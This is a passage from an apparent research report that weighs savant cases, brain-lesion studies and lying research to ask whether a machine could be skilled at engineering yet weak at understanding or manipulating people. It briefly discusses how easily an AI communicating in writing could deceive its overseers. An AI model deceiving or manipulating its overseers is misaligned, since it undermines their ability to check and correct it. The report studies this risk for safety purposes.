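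A low IQ can also hide considerable strengths. *Defining the clinical and cognitive phenotype of child savants* (2017) reports that savant children had excellent working memory and did better than other autistic children on tests of analytic skill. Working memory helps with many kinds of problem, so even a narrow skill may depend on something fairly general. Some people without a disability are also calendar calculators, including the mathematicians Alexander Aitken and John Conway, as *Effective Connectivity Reveals Strategy Differences in an Expert Calculator* points out.

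### James Henry Pullen

James Henry Pullen (1835–1916) was probably the savant who came closest to being an engineer. He lived for more than 60 years at Earlswood Asylum in Surrey, an institution for people with intellectual disabilities. According to *The Life of James Henry Pullen* (Ward, 2015), he spoke his first word at seven and never mastered reading or writing. He learned woodworking at Earlswood, and by about age 20 he was a paid carpenter there with his own workshop.

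Pullen's masterpiece was a ten-foot model of Isambard Kingdom Brunel's steamship, the *Great Eastern*. Tredgold (1929), in *Idiot Savants*, says it took him three years and three months. He drew careful plans, then fixed the planks with more than a million wooden pins, which he made with a machine of his own design. The model had 5,585 copper rivets and 13 lifeboats, and pulleys raised the upper deck to show furnished cabins below. He also built a 13-foot giant whose internal mechanism turned its head, moved its eyes and mouth, and raised its arms.

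Pullen clearly did more than repeat a fixed routine. He chose projects, planned them years ahead and invented tools when he needed them. Tredgold, a doctor who met Pullen when Pullen was 78, thought he had far more initiative and resourcefulness than the other residents had.

Pullen's models reproduced how ships looked better than how they worked. Tredgold believed that his model of the *Great Eastern* had capsized when first put in water, though someone later fixed the problem. A picture of a ship doesn't show how to distribute the weight inside. Pullen copied the rigging of his earlier warship, the *Princess Alexandra*, from a picture on a handkerchief, and the Langdon Down Museum's *Pullen's Ships* points out that its bow and stern belong to different periods. A model can still be excellent without being a seaworthy design.

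Nobody knows how much general ability Pullen had. He grew up long before IQ tests, and the diagnoses conflict. Tredgold thought that deafness had held back Pullen's mental development. Ward (2005), in *The Victorian genius of Earlswood*, favored a diagnosis of autism, but in a later booklet Ward doubted this and suggested a language disorder that ran in the family, since Pullen's brother had similar trouble with speech. One of Ward's reasons for doubting autism is that Pullen valued his teachers and wanted to marry, but this is weak evidence because many autistic people want close relationships.

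Pullen could also count, tell the time and handle money, and he went on holiday alone and sold his carvings in local pubs. If deafness or a language disorder was his main difficulty, his reasoning may have been average or better. In that case, the asylum would have misjudged an able craftsman, and his work would not be evidence that someone can be good at engineering without general ability.

Pullen seems to have been easier to fool. When he wanted to leave and marry, the asylum's committee gave him a naval uniform and told him he could be an admiral instead. Tredgold says he never mentioned marriage again, but Ward reports that he remained distressed for a long time. Pullen could still be dangerous despite his limited grasp of people. He took a violent dislike to a steward and built a guillotine-like device over a door to kill him. It went off a fraction of a second too late. The plan required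 mechanical skill and some idea of where the steward would walk, but Pullen didn't need to persuade anyone.

Several of Pullen's models survive and leave no doubt about his craftsmanship, but the written records of his life are less reliable. Ward says that he moved to Earlswood in 1850, while Langdon Down Museum's *The Genius of Earlswood Asylum* gives the year as 1855. Ward also says that a model building won the bronze medal in Paris, but the museum's notes credit the medal to the *Princess Alexandra*. Tredgold learned of Pullen's youth secondhand, and the asylum had good reason to advertise Pullen as a genius because it relied partly on charitable subscribers.

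### Mr. A and Mr. Z

*An Idiot Savant with Unusual Mechanical Ability* (Hoffman and Reeves, 1979) describes a man with less impressive skills but a much clearer record. "Mr. A" lived in an American institution, had damaged hearing and could write only his name. His IQ was usually between 55 and 65, and a learning test scored against deaf people's development put him at 62, so difficulty with spoken language doesn't seem to fully explain his low scores.

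Mr. A repaired clocks, hot plates and bicycles. He worked too slowly for standard mechanical tests, so the researchers gave him a broken alarm clock and a ten-speed bicycle with several faults. Within an hour, he traced the clock's problem to a break in the wiring, then shrugged and handed the clock back. He found all the bicycle's faults over two evenings and gestured to show which tools he needed.

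This is real diagnostic skill, and Mr. A also chose his own projects, such as connecting his stereo, headphones and lamp to one switch beside his bed. But he had worked on familiar machines since his school days, often for hours every evening, and staff had taught him to use power tools. Competent repair work also falls well short of expert engineering design.

A similar case is less informative about general ability. *Idiot Savant with Unusual Mechanical Ability* (Brink, 1980) describes "Mr. Z", who survived a bullet through the left side of his brain at age nine. He could no longer do arithmetic or write complete words, but he later modified bicycles with gears and designed a punching bag that moved like an opponent. Brink gives no IQ score for him and argues that IQ tests give too much weight to language and abstract concepts.

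### From fixed problems to engineering

Savants show that someone can become highly skilled in a regular, well-practiced field without high general ability, at least as IQ tests measure it. Calendar calculation is almost ideal for developing such skill because the rules don't change, the answer is always one of seven weekdays, and a calendar shows immediately whether the answer was right. A savant can practice the same kind of problem for years.

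Someone designing a water pump for a remote village has to decide whether low cost matters more than durability, notice that sand could clog the valves, find out which spare parts the villagers can get, and change the plan when the first version fails. Practice on earlier pumps helps, but some of the problems will be new. Engineering therefore requires planning, choosing goals and handling unfamiliar situations, none of which calendar calculation tests.

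In these records, no savant with clearly low general ability has done the kind of open-ended design that the village pump requires. The cases closest to engineering are Pullen and Mr. A. Pullen planned and invented, but he may have had good general ability. Mr. A had low measured ability, but his documented successes were mostly repairs and modifications of ordinary household devices. An institution gave both men food, tools and plenty of free time.

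The narrower result is already familiar in machines, since a pocket calculator is excellent at arithmetic and has no general ability. It may still be useful to the designers of Hubinger's STEM AI. Protein folding, one of his examples, resembles calendar calculation in that the system can train on many problems of the same kind and compare its answers with known ones. A machine for protein folding might need much less general ability than one that has to design the pump.

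## What brain damage shows about separate systems

Strokes, tumors and other diseases sometimes harm technical and social ability unequally. That couldn't happen if the two were inseparable, as driving red cars and driving blue cars are. But an unequal loss doesn't by itself mean that the brain has a separate system for each ability.

### Why one patient is not enough

Suppose social and technical ability draw on a single mental resource, and a healthy person has 100 units of it. A social test needs 70 units and a technical test needs 50. A patient left with 60 units after a stroke will fail the social test and pass the technical one. The patient fails the social test only because it needs more of the resource, but a doctor might wrongly conclude that the stroke had destroyed a separate system for understanding people.

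Neuropsychologists speak of a dissociation when brain damage impairs one ability and spares another. For example, patients with damage to the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, may have trouble telling things apart by sight but not by touch. This alone doesn't show that the two abilities depend on separate systems, because sight might just be more vulnerable to damage there. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) traces the standard remedy to a 1955 article by the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber. He also wanted a second patient, with damage somewhere else, who had trouble with touch but not with sight. He called the combined pattern a double dissociation.

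In the example, a loss that leaves 40 units breaks both abilities, and no loss breaks only the technical one. A patient who failed the technical test but passed the social test would therefore rule out this explanation.

Partial scores are harder to interpret than passes and failures because they can resemble a double dissociation even when both patients have lost some of the same resource. Suppose patient A gets 80% on the technical test and 60% on the social one, while patient B gets 20% and 40%. Each patient does better on a different test, but A outscores B on both. B may have lost more of a resource that both tests need, with technical scores falling faster as that resource shrinks. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes this as a resource artefact. To rule it out, each patient has to outscore the other on one of the tests.

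### What a double dissociation can't prove

Hardly anyone would now call a double dissociation "conclusive proof", as Teuber did. According to Davies, the inference to separate systems assumes that the mind has somewhat independent components, that healthy people all have the same ones, and that damage removes components without adding new ones or reorganizing the rest. Even if these assumptions hold, separate systems are only the best explanation of the results so far, and a better one may turn up, as in any other science.

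A single process could also help with one task and interfere with another, so that losing some of it would lower the score on the first task and raise it on the second. The psychologists John Dunn and Kim Kirsner showed in 1988 that a double dissociation doesn't generally justify inferring separate modules. In their 2003 paper, *What can we infer from double dissociations?*, they returned to the strong assumptions that the inference needs.

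Kadlec and van Rooij favor a stricter pattern from the 1988 paper, called a reversed association, which requires at least three patients or groups. Both scores rise between one pair of them, but between another pair one score rises while the other falls. No single process can produce this if having more of it always moves a given score in the same direction.

A different objection comes from artificial neural networks. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, trained a network to map written words to their meanings. As *Commentary on Thomas* explains, concrete words such as "chair" had more features of meaning than abstract ones, so they made better use of the network's feedback connections and depended less on its forward connections. Damage to the forward connections mainly harmed performance on abstract words, and damage to the feedback connections mainly harmed performance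 on concrete ones. A researcher applying the usual reasoning to these results would wrongly infer that the network had a separate module for each kind of word.

Bullinaria thinks this is mostly a disagreement about terminology, since the network did have two parts that did different work. In Bullinaria's own simulations, damaged networks without such a division showed only single dissociations, once the effects of small network size and uneven practice across words were removed. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, are more skeptical. They found apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism and argue that these were just the extremes of a bell curve. If researchers see many patients and publish the most striking cases, some opposite pairs will turn up by chance. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* reports a similar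 exercise with a simple electrical system and concludes that double dissociations typically won't reveal a system's real modules.

These objections matter less to someone who wants to build a machine without social ability than to someone who wants to map the mind. Plaut's network had no module for abstract words, but damage in the right place still made it lose more abstract words than concrete ones. A designer needs to know whether removing some part of a system would take away most of its social ability and little of its technical ability, whatever that part is called.

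### Frontal patients and faux pas

The most useful studies of patients examine how much of a social problem comes from a general loss of reasoning. Neurologists have long associated the frontal lobes, behind the forehead, with planning and self-control, and people with damage there do badly on many tests of both. They also tend to lose fluid intelligence. *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions* (Roca, Parr and colleagues, 2010) examines whether this loss explains their poor scores on the other tests.

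Researchers tested 44 patients in Cambridge and Buenos Aires, most of whom had had a stroke or an operation for a tumor, and 33 healthy people. Judging by their reading, both groups had an average IQ of about 110 before the patients' brain damage. On a timed test of puzzles with geometric figures, the patients averaged 91 and the healthy people 104, a gap of 0.8 standard deviations.

In one of the executive tests, people sort cards by color, shape or number and must work out by trial and error which rule applies. After six correct cards in a row, the rule changes. In another test, verbal fluency, they name as many words as they can that begin with a given letter.

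A smaller group of 21 patients and 25 healthy people took further tests, including the Eyes test and 20 short stories, half of which contained a faux pas. In the Hotel test, people have 15 minutes to try five office jobs, such as sorting coins and proofreading, and should spend about three minutes on each. Patients often get absorbed in one job and neglect the others.

To control for fluid intelligence, the researchers fitted a line that predicts each test score from the puzzle score. If an injury has only lowered fluid intelligence, patients' scores will be lower but still on the line. If it has damaged something more specific, their test scores will fall below the line.

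The next table gives the gap between patients and healthy people in standard deviations. The "expected gap" is a rough estimate of how far lower fluid intelligence alone would reduce the patients' scores. It is the 0.8 multiplied by each test's correlation with the puzzles, and it assumes that the 21 patients had lost about as much fluid intelligence as the full group.

| Test | Actual gap | Expected gap | p before control | p after control |
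|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card sorting | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| Verbal fluency | 0.72 | 0.45 | below 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Gambling with cards | 0.53 | 0.41 | below 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Explaining proverbs | 1.27 | 0.26 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Hotel | 1.14 | 0.20 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Faux pas stories | 0.89 | 0.25 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Eyes test | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

Lower fluid intelligence explains nearly all of the patients' trouble with card sorting. After correcting for it, the t statistic, which compares a difference with its uncertainty, fell from 2.27 to 0.35. For verbal fluency it fell from 3.09 to 1.48, which is no longer statistically significant, though a real difference is still possible. Fluid intelligence explains less than a third of the patients' deficit on the faux pas stories.

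An imperfect puzzle test would make the correction too small, but probably not by enough to matter. Even with a reliability of only 0.70, the expected gap on the faux pas stories would rise from 0.25 to about 0.35, still far short of 0.89. Forgetting the story is also an unlikely explanation, because the patients had the text in front of them and the researchers checked that they knew the basic facts.

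The patients still understood people well enough to recognize most faux pas, though. They made nearly three times as many mistakes as the healthy group, but they judged 17.5 of the 20 stories correctly, compared with 19.1 for the healthy group.

### The same pattern in other diseases

The same team later studied other conditions that affect the frontal lobes. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in multiple sclerosis* (Goitia, Bruno and colleagues, 2020) is the strongest replication. Multiple sclerosis damages the insulation around nerve fibers, which disrupts communication within the brain. The 36 patients were mildly disabled, but they did worse than 42 healthy people on matrices, card sorting, verbal fluency and a test of connecting numbers and letters in alternating order.

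After the researchers controlled for matrix reasoning, none of the differences on the executive tests was significant. The difference on the faux pas stories remained (F = 18.3, p below 0.001), including after separate corrections for fatigue and depression, which are common in multiple sclerosis. Within each group, people who were better at matrices did hardly any better on the stories, with an average correlation of 0.10. But the healthy people averaged 19.4 out of 20 on the stories, so their scores varied too little to show much of a correlation.

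The result for bipolar disorder was weaker. Goitia, Manes and colleagues (2017), in *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in euthymic Bipolar Disorder*, gave the faux pas stories to 24 patients whose mood was stable and 35 healthy people. The patients scored 16.7 and the healthy people 18.6. Controlling for general ability raised the p-value from 0.002 to 0.055, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. By the same rough calculation as before, general ability accounts for a little under half of the gap. With so few patients, the result is at least as consistent with a smaller social deficit as with no deficit.

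*The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia* (Roca, Manes and colleagues, 2014) compared 15 patients with 14 healthy people. After correction for fluid intelligence, the groups no longer differed significantly in card sorting or verbal fluency (p = 0.27 and 0.56), but they still differed on the Hotel test and the gambling test (p = 0.03 and below 0.01). This supports the idea that fluid intelligence doesn't explain every difference in performance. The study is sometimes listed with the others, but it had no social test, so it isn't evidence about understanding people.

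The same paper summarizes the team's earlier studies of Parkinson's disease and frontotemporal dementia. Frontotemporal dementia damages the frontal and temporal lobes and often changes social behavior early on. In both diseases, lower fluid intelligence explained patients' problems with standard executive tests, but not their problems with social tests or with managing several tasks.

Overlapping groups of researchers ran all these studies, using the same set of stories. Other teams have challenged their claims about the executive tests. In *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory* (Chan, MacPherson and colleagues, 2018), 39 frontal patients produced 31 words on average on the fluency test, compared with 50 for 46 healthy people. The difference remained large after controlling for matrix reasoning (p below 0.001). *Fluency and rule breaking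 behaviour in the frontal cortex* likewise concludes that verbal fluency can't be reduced to fluid intelligence.

Fluid intelligence may not fully explain the card-sorting problem either. *A Meta-Analysis of Relationships between Measures of Wisconsin Card Sorting and Intelligence* (Kopp, Maldonado and colleagues, 2019) combined 72 samples and found only low to medium correlations between card sorting and IQ. The correlation among Roca's patients and controls was unusually high, at 0.61, and a lower one would have left more of the card-sorting problem unexplained. These doubts don't undermine the faux pas result, but they make it less special, because fluid intelligence may also fail to explain many other problems after frontal damage.

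### Whether the remaining problem is social

Roca's frontal patients also had more trouble with proverbs and the Hotel test than their fluid intelligence predicted, and neither is a test of understanding people. Among patients and healthy people combined, those who did worse than predicted on one of these tests tended to do worse than predicted on the others. The six patients who fell furthest below their predicted scores mostly had damage toward the front of the frontal lobes, especially on the right. In the whole group, more damage in the right front region went with scores further below prediction (a correlation of −0.59).

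The researchers suggest that these tests all require people to keep two contexts in mind at once. In a faux pas story, the speaker doesn't know that the remark is hurtful, but the listener does. In the Hotel test, someone has to stop sorting coins and remember the larger plan. If the researchers are right, the damaged ability is not specifically social, and an engineer would need it too, for example to remember while designing a pump's valves that the villagers can't get spare parts.

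The multiple sclerosis patients don't quite fit this account. They did clearly worse on the faux pas stories but not significantly worse on the Hotel test, which they should also have found hard if a single ability were responsible.

A later study by some of the same researchers suggests a more complicated explanation. Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2021), in *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, gave a dozen stories about everyday life to 32 patients with damage in various parts of the brain and 30 healthy people. In one story, Gabrielle is short of money but buys her sister a bracelet, then overhears her sister say that it looks cheap. Participants decide how Gabrielle feels, what she should do about her sister, and how she should deal with her bills, with options that include robbing a bank.

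The patients got 17% of the questions wrong, compared with 12% for the healthy people. The patients also took longer over each correct answer, 10.5 seconds compared with 7 seconds. Both differences remained after the researchers controlled for fluid intelligence, but the researchers combined the social, emotional and practical questions into one score. Among the 14 patients with purely frontal damage, the difference in errors was no longer significant.

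The patients with the largest unexplained problems had damage scattered all over the brain. Smith and colleagues conclude that realistic tasks are sensitive to brain damage because they have many parts that can go wrong. The same could be true of understanding people in general. If so, an injury almost anywhere might make someone a little worse at it, but no single injury would remove it cleanly. There would then be no single part that a designer could leave out to make a machine weak at understanding people.

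### Where fluid intelligence is in the brain

The largest mapping study suggests that fluid intelligence depends on a fairly limited area of the brain, not on the whole brain equally. In *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022) gave 12 matrix puzzles to 165 healthy people and 227 patients with damage on one side of the brain, 146 with frontal damage and 81 with damage elsewhere. Only the frontal patients did worse than the healthy group, and damage on the right did more harm than damage on the left.

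Other studies put fluid or general intelligence in different parts of the brain. Many researchers attribute it to the multiple-demand network, frontal and parietal regions that become active during many kinds of difficult tasks. Smith and colleagues found that patients with more damage to this network scored lower on the geometric puzzles (a correlation of 0.53). Cipolotti and colleagues found no such link, but they compared 153 patients who had damage to the network with only 23 who had none. *An integrative architecture for general intelligence and executive function revealed by lesion mapping* (Barbey, Colom and colleagues, 2012) studied 182 patients and found that lower general intelligence went with damage mainly on the left side of the brain. It used a broad IQ test that includes vocabulary, which may explain some of the disagreement.

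None of these mapping studies tested social ability, so they can't show how far the brain areas behind it overlap with those behind general ability. Cipolotti's map includes the right frontal lobe, which was also linked to the unexplained problems of Roca's patients. A tumor there could easily damage two neighboring systems at once.

Brain scans of healthy people seem to separate the two abilities more clearly. Fluid intelligence tests activate the multiple-demand network, while thinking about other people is associated with the default mode network, which tends to become less active during many demanding tasks. If the two kinds of thinking use different networks, damage to the default mode network should impair people's social judgment but not their reasoning.

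Smith and colleagues could check part of this because they measured the damage to each network. As expected, damage to the default mode network didn't predict lower scores on the puzzles. But it didn't predict errors on the everyday stories either (a correlation of −0.15). Their story score covered more than social judgment, so this isn't a decisive test. Still, it is a reminder that scans show which regions are active during a task, not which ones are necessary for it. Cipolotti and colleagues give the example of language, which often activates both sides of the brain but is usually lost through damage to the left.

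### Intelligent people who make bad decisions

The most famous case seems to show intact intelligence alongside a ruined social life. In 1985, Eslinger and Damasio described a patient known as EVR, who was a successful accountant until surgeons removed a tumor from the underside of his frontal lobes when he was 35. His IQ afterwards was well above average, but he lost jobs, went into business with a man of doubtful reputation, went bankrupt and was divorced twice. He could take hours to choose a restaurant.

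EVR still knew how people behave, but he had difficulty using that knowledge to run his own life. In 1991, Saver and Damasio asked him about social situations, such as what someone could do to solve a problem with another person and what would probably happen next. He did as well as healthy people or better. His social ability, as this report uses the term, was largely intact, at least when he answered questions in a laboratory.

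EVR is therefore a poor example of technical ability without social ability, and more useful as a warning that tests of either can mislead. A person or a machine can answer questions about people very well and act quite differently when something is at stake. EVR's test results were better than his decisions, the opposite of what Livingston and colleagues found in adolescents who compensated.

EVR's high IQ may also overstate how well he could reason. Standard IQ tests of that period heavily weighted knowledge, which frontal damage often spares. Cipolotti and colleagues mention three frontal patients who scored quite differently on such a test and on a test of fluid intelligence. But EVR passed the card-sorting test, which suggests that he reasoned fairly well.

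In 1991, Shallice and Burgess reported three other patients with frontal lobe damage who did well on most standard tests but did badly when they had to run errands in a shopping street while following a few simple rules. Like EVR, they had more trouble in real life than in the laboratory. Their difficulty was mainly with organizing their time, which would have hurt them in engineering too.

A case from 2004 suggests that frontal damage does not always harm social understanding. Bird and colleagues studied a woman, known as GT, after a rare stroke destroyed much of the inner surface of both her frontal lobes. Scans of healthy people had suggested that this area was essential for theory of mind. GT had trouble with planning and memory, but she had no significant impairment on tests of what other people think. She could therefore manage these tests without much of an area that seems to be involved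 when healthy people think about others.

### The reverse pattern

A convincing double dissociation would also need patients who have lost fluid intelligence but still understand people as well as before. There is little evidence that such patients exist.

GT comes closest among these cases because her planning was poor but her theory of mind was not. Planning is only one part of technical ability, though, and hers is a single case.

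Roca's results on the Eyes test fit a weak link between fluid intelligence and skill at reading faces, but they don't show that the patients' social ability was specially protected. The 20 patients who took the test averaged 13.9 out of 17, close to the healthy people's 14.2, although their reasoning ability had apparently declined. Eyes test scores correlate so weakly with fluid intelligence that this decline would be expected to produce a gap of only about a quarter of a standard deviation, almost exactly what the researchers found. With 20 patients, they had little chance of detecting a difference that small.

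The Eyes test is also easier than a faux pas story to pass without much reasoning, and this version had only two word choices for each photograph.

The best case for separate systems therefore relies on two kinds of evidence, both incomplete. There is fairly solid evidence that several groups of patients understand faux pas less well than their reasoning predicts. A few results hint that people can lose reasoning ability and keep their social understanding, but nobody in these studies clearly did. The adults with Williams syndrome in Kamps and colleagues' study have something like this second profile, but they were born with it. *Commentary on Thomas* warns against uncritically applying the usual reasoning about dissociations to developmental conditions, where the brain grew differently from the start instead of losing a part.

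The first half is more relevant to a machine that is good at engineering and weak at understanding people. It counts against the strong claim that the two abilities can't be separated at all. But Roca's frontal patients had also lost some fluid intelligence, and they still got most of the stories right. They were only a little worse at understanding people than expected, so they aren't examples of people who are brilliant at engineering but have no idea what others are thinking.

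### Finished brains and learning ones

Byrnes expects a general learner to rebuild a missing social ability, and patients with brain damage provide a rough test of this. Roca's smaller group had 21 patients, 20 of whom have results for the faux pas stories. At least 15 of the 21 had been living with their injury for two years or more. The patients had daily contact with other people and good reason to get along with them, but they had not fully regained the social ability they had lost.

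This is mild evidence that a lost skill is not easy to rebuild, but the injury had also reduced the reasoning they would have needed to rebuild it. Smith's patients gave slow, mostly correct answers, which could mean that some of them were using deliberate reasoning, as autistic people who compensate say they do. The general slowness that often follows brain damage could equally explain those answers.

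Patients can show even less about whether technical and social ability depend on each other during development. EVR had lived an ordinary life for 35 years before his operation. By then he had learned to talk, been to school, and worked with colleagues who explained things to him and corrected his mistakes. Even if he could still do arithmetic afterwards, he might not have been able to learn it without understanding his teachers.

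People may need an ability to learn a skill but not to use it later, just as builders need scaffolding to put up walls that then stand without it. Van der Maas and colleagues give short-term memory as an example. Training a machine on physics while keeping it from learning about people is like building without the scaffolding, and studies of injured adults can't show how far that machine would get.

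## Whether understanding people brings the ability to manipulate them

Most social tests measure how well someone understands other people, but the worry about machines is that they will manipulate people, which takes several more steps.

### The steps from reading people to steering them

Suppose an engineer wants an inspector to approve a bridge with some welds that nobody has checked. He has to predict how the inspector will behave, for example that she will skim a long report late on a Friday. He has to turn that prediction into a plan, such as handing her a 200-page report at four o'clock. Then he has to carry out the plan, answering her questions without hesitating or contradicting himself. He also has to want to do all this.

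Any of these steps can fail while the others work. EVR, the accountant with frontal brain damage, could say what people would probably do but managed his own dealings with them badly. If the engineer predicts the inspector correctly 80% of the time, then picks a suitable plan 70% of the time and carries it out successfully 80% of the time, he will succeed in about 45% of his attempts (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8). If he is a poor actor and carries it out successfully only 10% of the time, he will succeed in about 6%, even though he understands the inspector just as well.

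A weak step gives less protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had a 5.6% chance of success, 50 independent attempts would have a 94% chance of at least one success. But an inspector who caught the engineer once would probably check every weld from then on.

People may also be able to manipulate others without much prediction. *Autistic adults' inclination to lie in everyday situations* (Bagnall, Russell and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which autistic adults were often more likely than other adults to deceive a computer opponent. One suggestion is that autistic people who do well at such a task learn from the opponent's behavior through effortful reasoning, without much theory of mind. A game without a human opponent may have suited them, so the result might not carry over to deceiving people. But an engineer could learn by trial and error what gets an inspector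 to sign, without knowing why it works.

### Outguessing another player

Competitive games test whether people can predict what an opponent will do and act on the prediction. Fe, Gill and Prowse (2020), in *Cognitive Skills, Strategic Sophistication, and Life Outcomes*, had 730 children aged 5 to 12 at five Spanish schools play these games. They measured the children's fluid intelligence with matrix puzzles and their theory of mind with stories about what the characters believed or wanted. The two scores correlated at 0.28.

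In one game, each child asked for between one and six tokens and received that many. A child who asked for exactly one token less than an unseen partner got ten more. The obvious request is six. A child who expects the partner to ask for six should ask for five, and a child who expects five should ask for four. Given the children's requests, five was the best choice, earning 6.8 tokens on average compared with 6.0 for six.

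The children asked for five 19% of the time. Scoring one standard deviation higher in theory of mind raised that by 1.7 percentage points, and scoring one standard deviation higher on matrix puzzles raised it by 1.9. The effect of theory of mind was not significant at the usual 5% level. It was clearer when the researchers compared children above and below the median in theory of mind for their age, who differed by five percentage points.

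The older children also adjusted to their opponent. When they learned that the opponent had scored below average on the matrix puzzles, 19% asked for four tokens, compared with 28% when the opponent had scored above average. They seem to have expected a clever opponent to think one step further.

Another game tested whether children understood each other's intentions. One child divided ten tokens with a partner, who could then give one back. Some children could either split the tokens equally or keep eight, which made an equal split generous. Others could either split them equally or keep only two, which made an equal split selfish. For each standard deviation increase in partners' theory of mind, the gap between how often they rewarded generous and selfish splits grew by 14 percentage points, compared with only one point for matrix puzzle scores.

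Fe and colleagues conclude that theory of mind helps children respond to intentions and that cognitive ability doesn't. But only 207 children received an equal split, and both estimates have wide margins of error. A rough calculation from their figures shows that the difference between the two estimates, 14 points and one point, could be due to chance.

In the token game, general reasoning was about as useful as theory of mind for outguessing an opponent. This is evidence against the hope that a brilliant engineering system would be helpless in a contest with people. But the children only had to guess an opponent's choice, while a manipulator has to cause one, and nobody in these games could change what another player believed.

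Fe and colleagues cite other studies that come closer to manipulation. Children aged three to eight with better theory of mind told more lies. Adults with better theory of mind cooperated less and earned more in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

### Lying and negotiating

Lies are easier to score than most kinds of manipulation, because listeners either believe them or don't. Children start lying spontaneously between the ages of two and three, according to *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations*. That is well before most children pass the Sally-Anne test, so a first lie may need very little theory of mind. But better liars also do better on stories that require theory of mind.

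In *You can't kid a kidder*, Wright, Berry and Bird (2012) had 51 adults compete at lying and detecting lies. In small groups, participants took turns spending about 20 seconds arguing for either their own opinion or its opposite, while the others judged whether the speaker was sincere. There were £50 prizes for the most believable speaker and the most accurate judge.

In one study, people who were better at spotting lies were also better at telling them, with a correlation of 0.35. This is some of the best evidence that people who read others well also deceive them well, and a later study by the same group found a higher correlation of 0.47. Theory of mind could explain the link, but so could experience with lying.

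IQ didn't predict success at either task. However, only 31 of the participants took the IQ test, and a true correlation of 0.2 would usually go undetected in a group that small.

A much larger Polish study did find a link. In *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?*, Sarzyńska-Wawer, Hanusz and colleagues (2023) asked 400 adults to argue both for and against their real views on subjects such as compulsory vaccination. Each person spoke without preparation on one subject and wrote about another. Three people read each text or transcript and judged whether it was sincere. Among the roughly 320 participants in the final analysis, those who did better on matrix puzzles told more believable spoken lies. Tests of working memory, task switching and verbal fluency did not improve the prediction.

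Matrix scores explained about 3% of the variation in how believable the spoken lies were, a correlation of about 0.17. If that correlation held at high levels of ability, someone three standard deviations above average in fluid intelligence would typically lie more convincingly than about 70% of people. That is a small advantage for someone with such exceptional reasoning.

The researchers found no significant link for written lies and suggest that time to prepare makes up for lower intelligence. But the estimated effects were 0.05 for spoken lies and 0.03 for written ones, each with a standard error of 0.02, so the two may not really differ. The judges also never heard or saw the speakers, so the study tested whether people could compose a convincing argument but not whether they could control their voice and expression while lying.

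Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues also describe two earlier studies with differing results. In one, 55 people told two true stories and one false one, and their intelligence was unrelated to how many listeners missed the lie. In the other, more intelligent people were better at faking a personality questionnaire to match what an employer wanted. Faking a questionnaire requires a good guess about the employer, but after that the person only has to tick boxes. Carrying out a deception is similarly easy for a machine that communicates with its overseers in writing, because it has no face or voice to control.

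Most people are also poor at detecting lies. The judges in the 2012 competition were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They missed about 43% of the lies, so a liar of ordinary skill has a fair chance of fooling a listener who can judge only by the speaker's words and manner. A listener who can check the claim directly, such as an inspector who tests the welds herself, is much harder to fool.

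Negotiation is closer to everyday influence, because the other side has to agree to something. In *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence*, Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein (2013) report a meta-analysis in which cognitive ability and emotional intelligence both predicted how negotiations turned out. Researchers had long believed that individual differences mattered little in negotiation, a belief that Sharma and colleagues traced to an early review of limited data.

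*Sense and sensibility*, a later study of a negotiation between an employee and a recruiter, found no link with general mental ability. People who were better at recognizing emotions reached deals worth more to the two sides combined, and their counterparts also gained more. This skill seems to have made them better partners. It would presumably also help someone who wanted to exploit the other side, so motive matters a great deal.

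### Whether intelligent people want to manipulate others

Psychologists usually measure the wish to manipulate through three personality traits called the dark triad. Machiavellianism is a cold, calculating readiness to use other people. Narcissism is a feeling of superiority and a need to dominate. Psychopathy combines superficial charm and deceit with a lack of remorse and empathy, and often with impulsiveness and crime.

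It would be useful to know whether very able engineers are more or less likely than others to have these traits. O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2013), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection*, tested two opposing hypotheses about intelligence. The "evil genius" hypothesis is that intelligent people are more exploitative, perhaps because they can avoid the consequences. The "compensatory" hypothesis is that less intelligent people manipulate others because they can't succeed in other ways. Across 48 samples with 10,313 people, the average correlations between intelligence and the three traits ranged from −0.05 to 0.03, which supports neither hypothesis.

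Michels (2022), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, reached almost the same result from 143 studies. The correlation with intelligence was 0.02 for both Machiavellianism and narcissism, and −0.08 for psychopathy. The impulsive and criminal side of psychopathy accounted for the negative correlation, while the side that includes charm and manipulation had no relation to intelligence. The agreement between the two reviews is reassuring because O'Boyle and colleagues had left out prisoners and psychiatric patients, while Michels included many offenders.

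One of Michels's own checks complicates this. Michels pooled the raw data from seven studies, with 966 people in all, and found a correlation of −0.32 between psychopathy and intelligence, although it was only about −0.1 within most of the studies. The pooled correlation could be stronger because the studies recruited different groups of people. Michels trusts the larger analysis more than this check.

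Questionnaires may also miss clever manipulators. O'Boyle and colleagues warn that people can distort their answers about Machiavellianism and psychopathy to look good. If intelligent people are better at this, the true correlation between these traits and intelligence could be higher than the measured one. This is less of a problem for psychopathy, because most of Michels's studies used a checklist that trained raters fill in.

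These traits do predict who tries to deceive. In *Dark personality traits and deception, and the short dark tetrad (SD4)*, 751 people reported how many puzzles they had solved, and the researchers classified the 74 who claimed more than 13 as liars. The liars scored higher on all three traits and on sadism, with correlations of 0.10 to 0.16.

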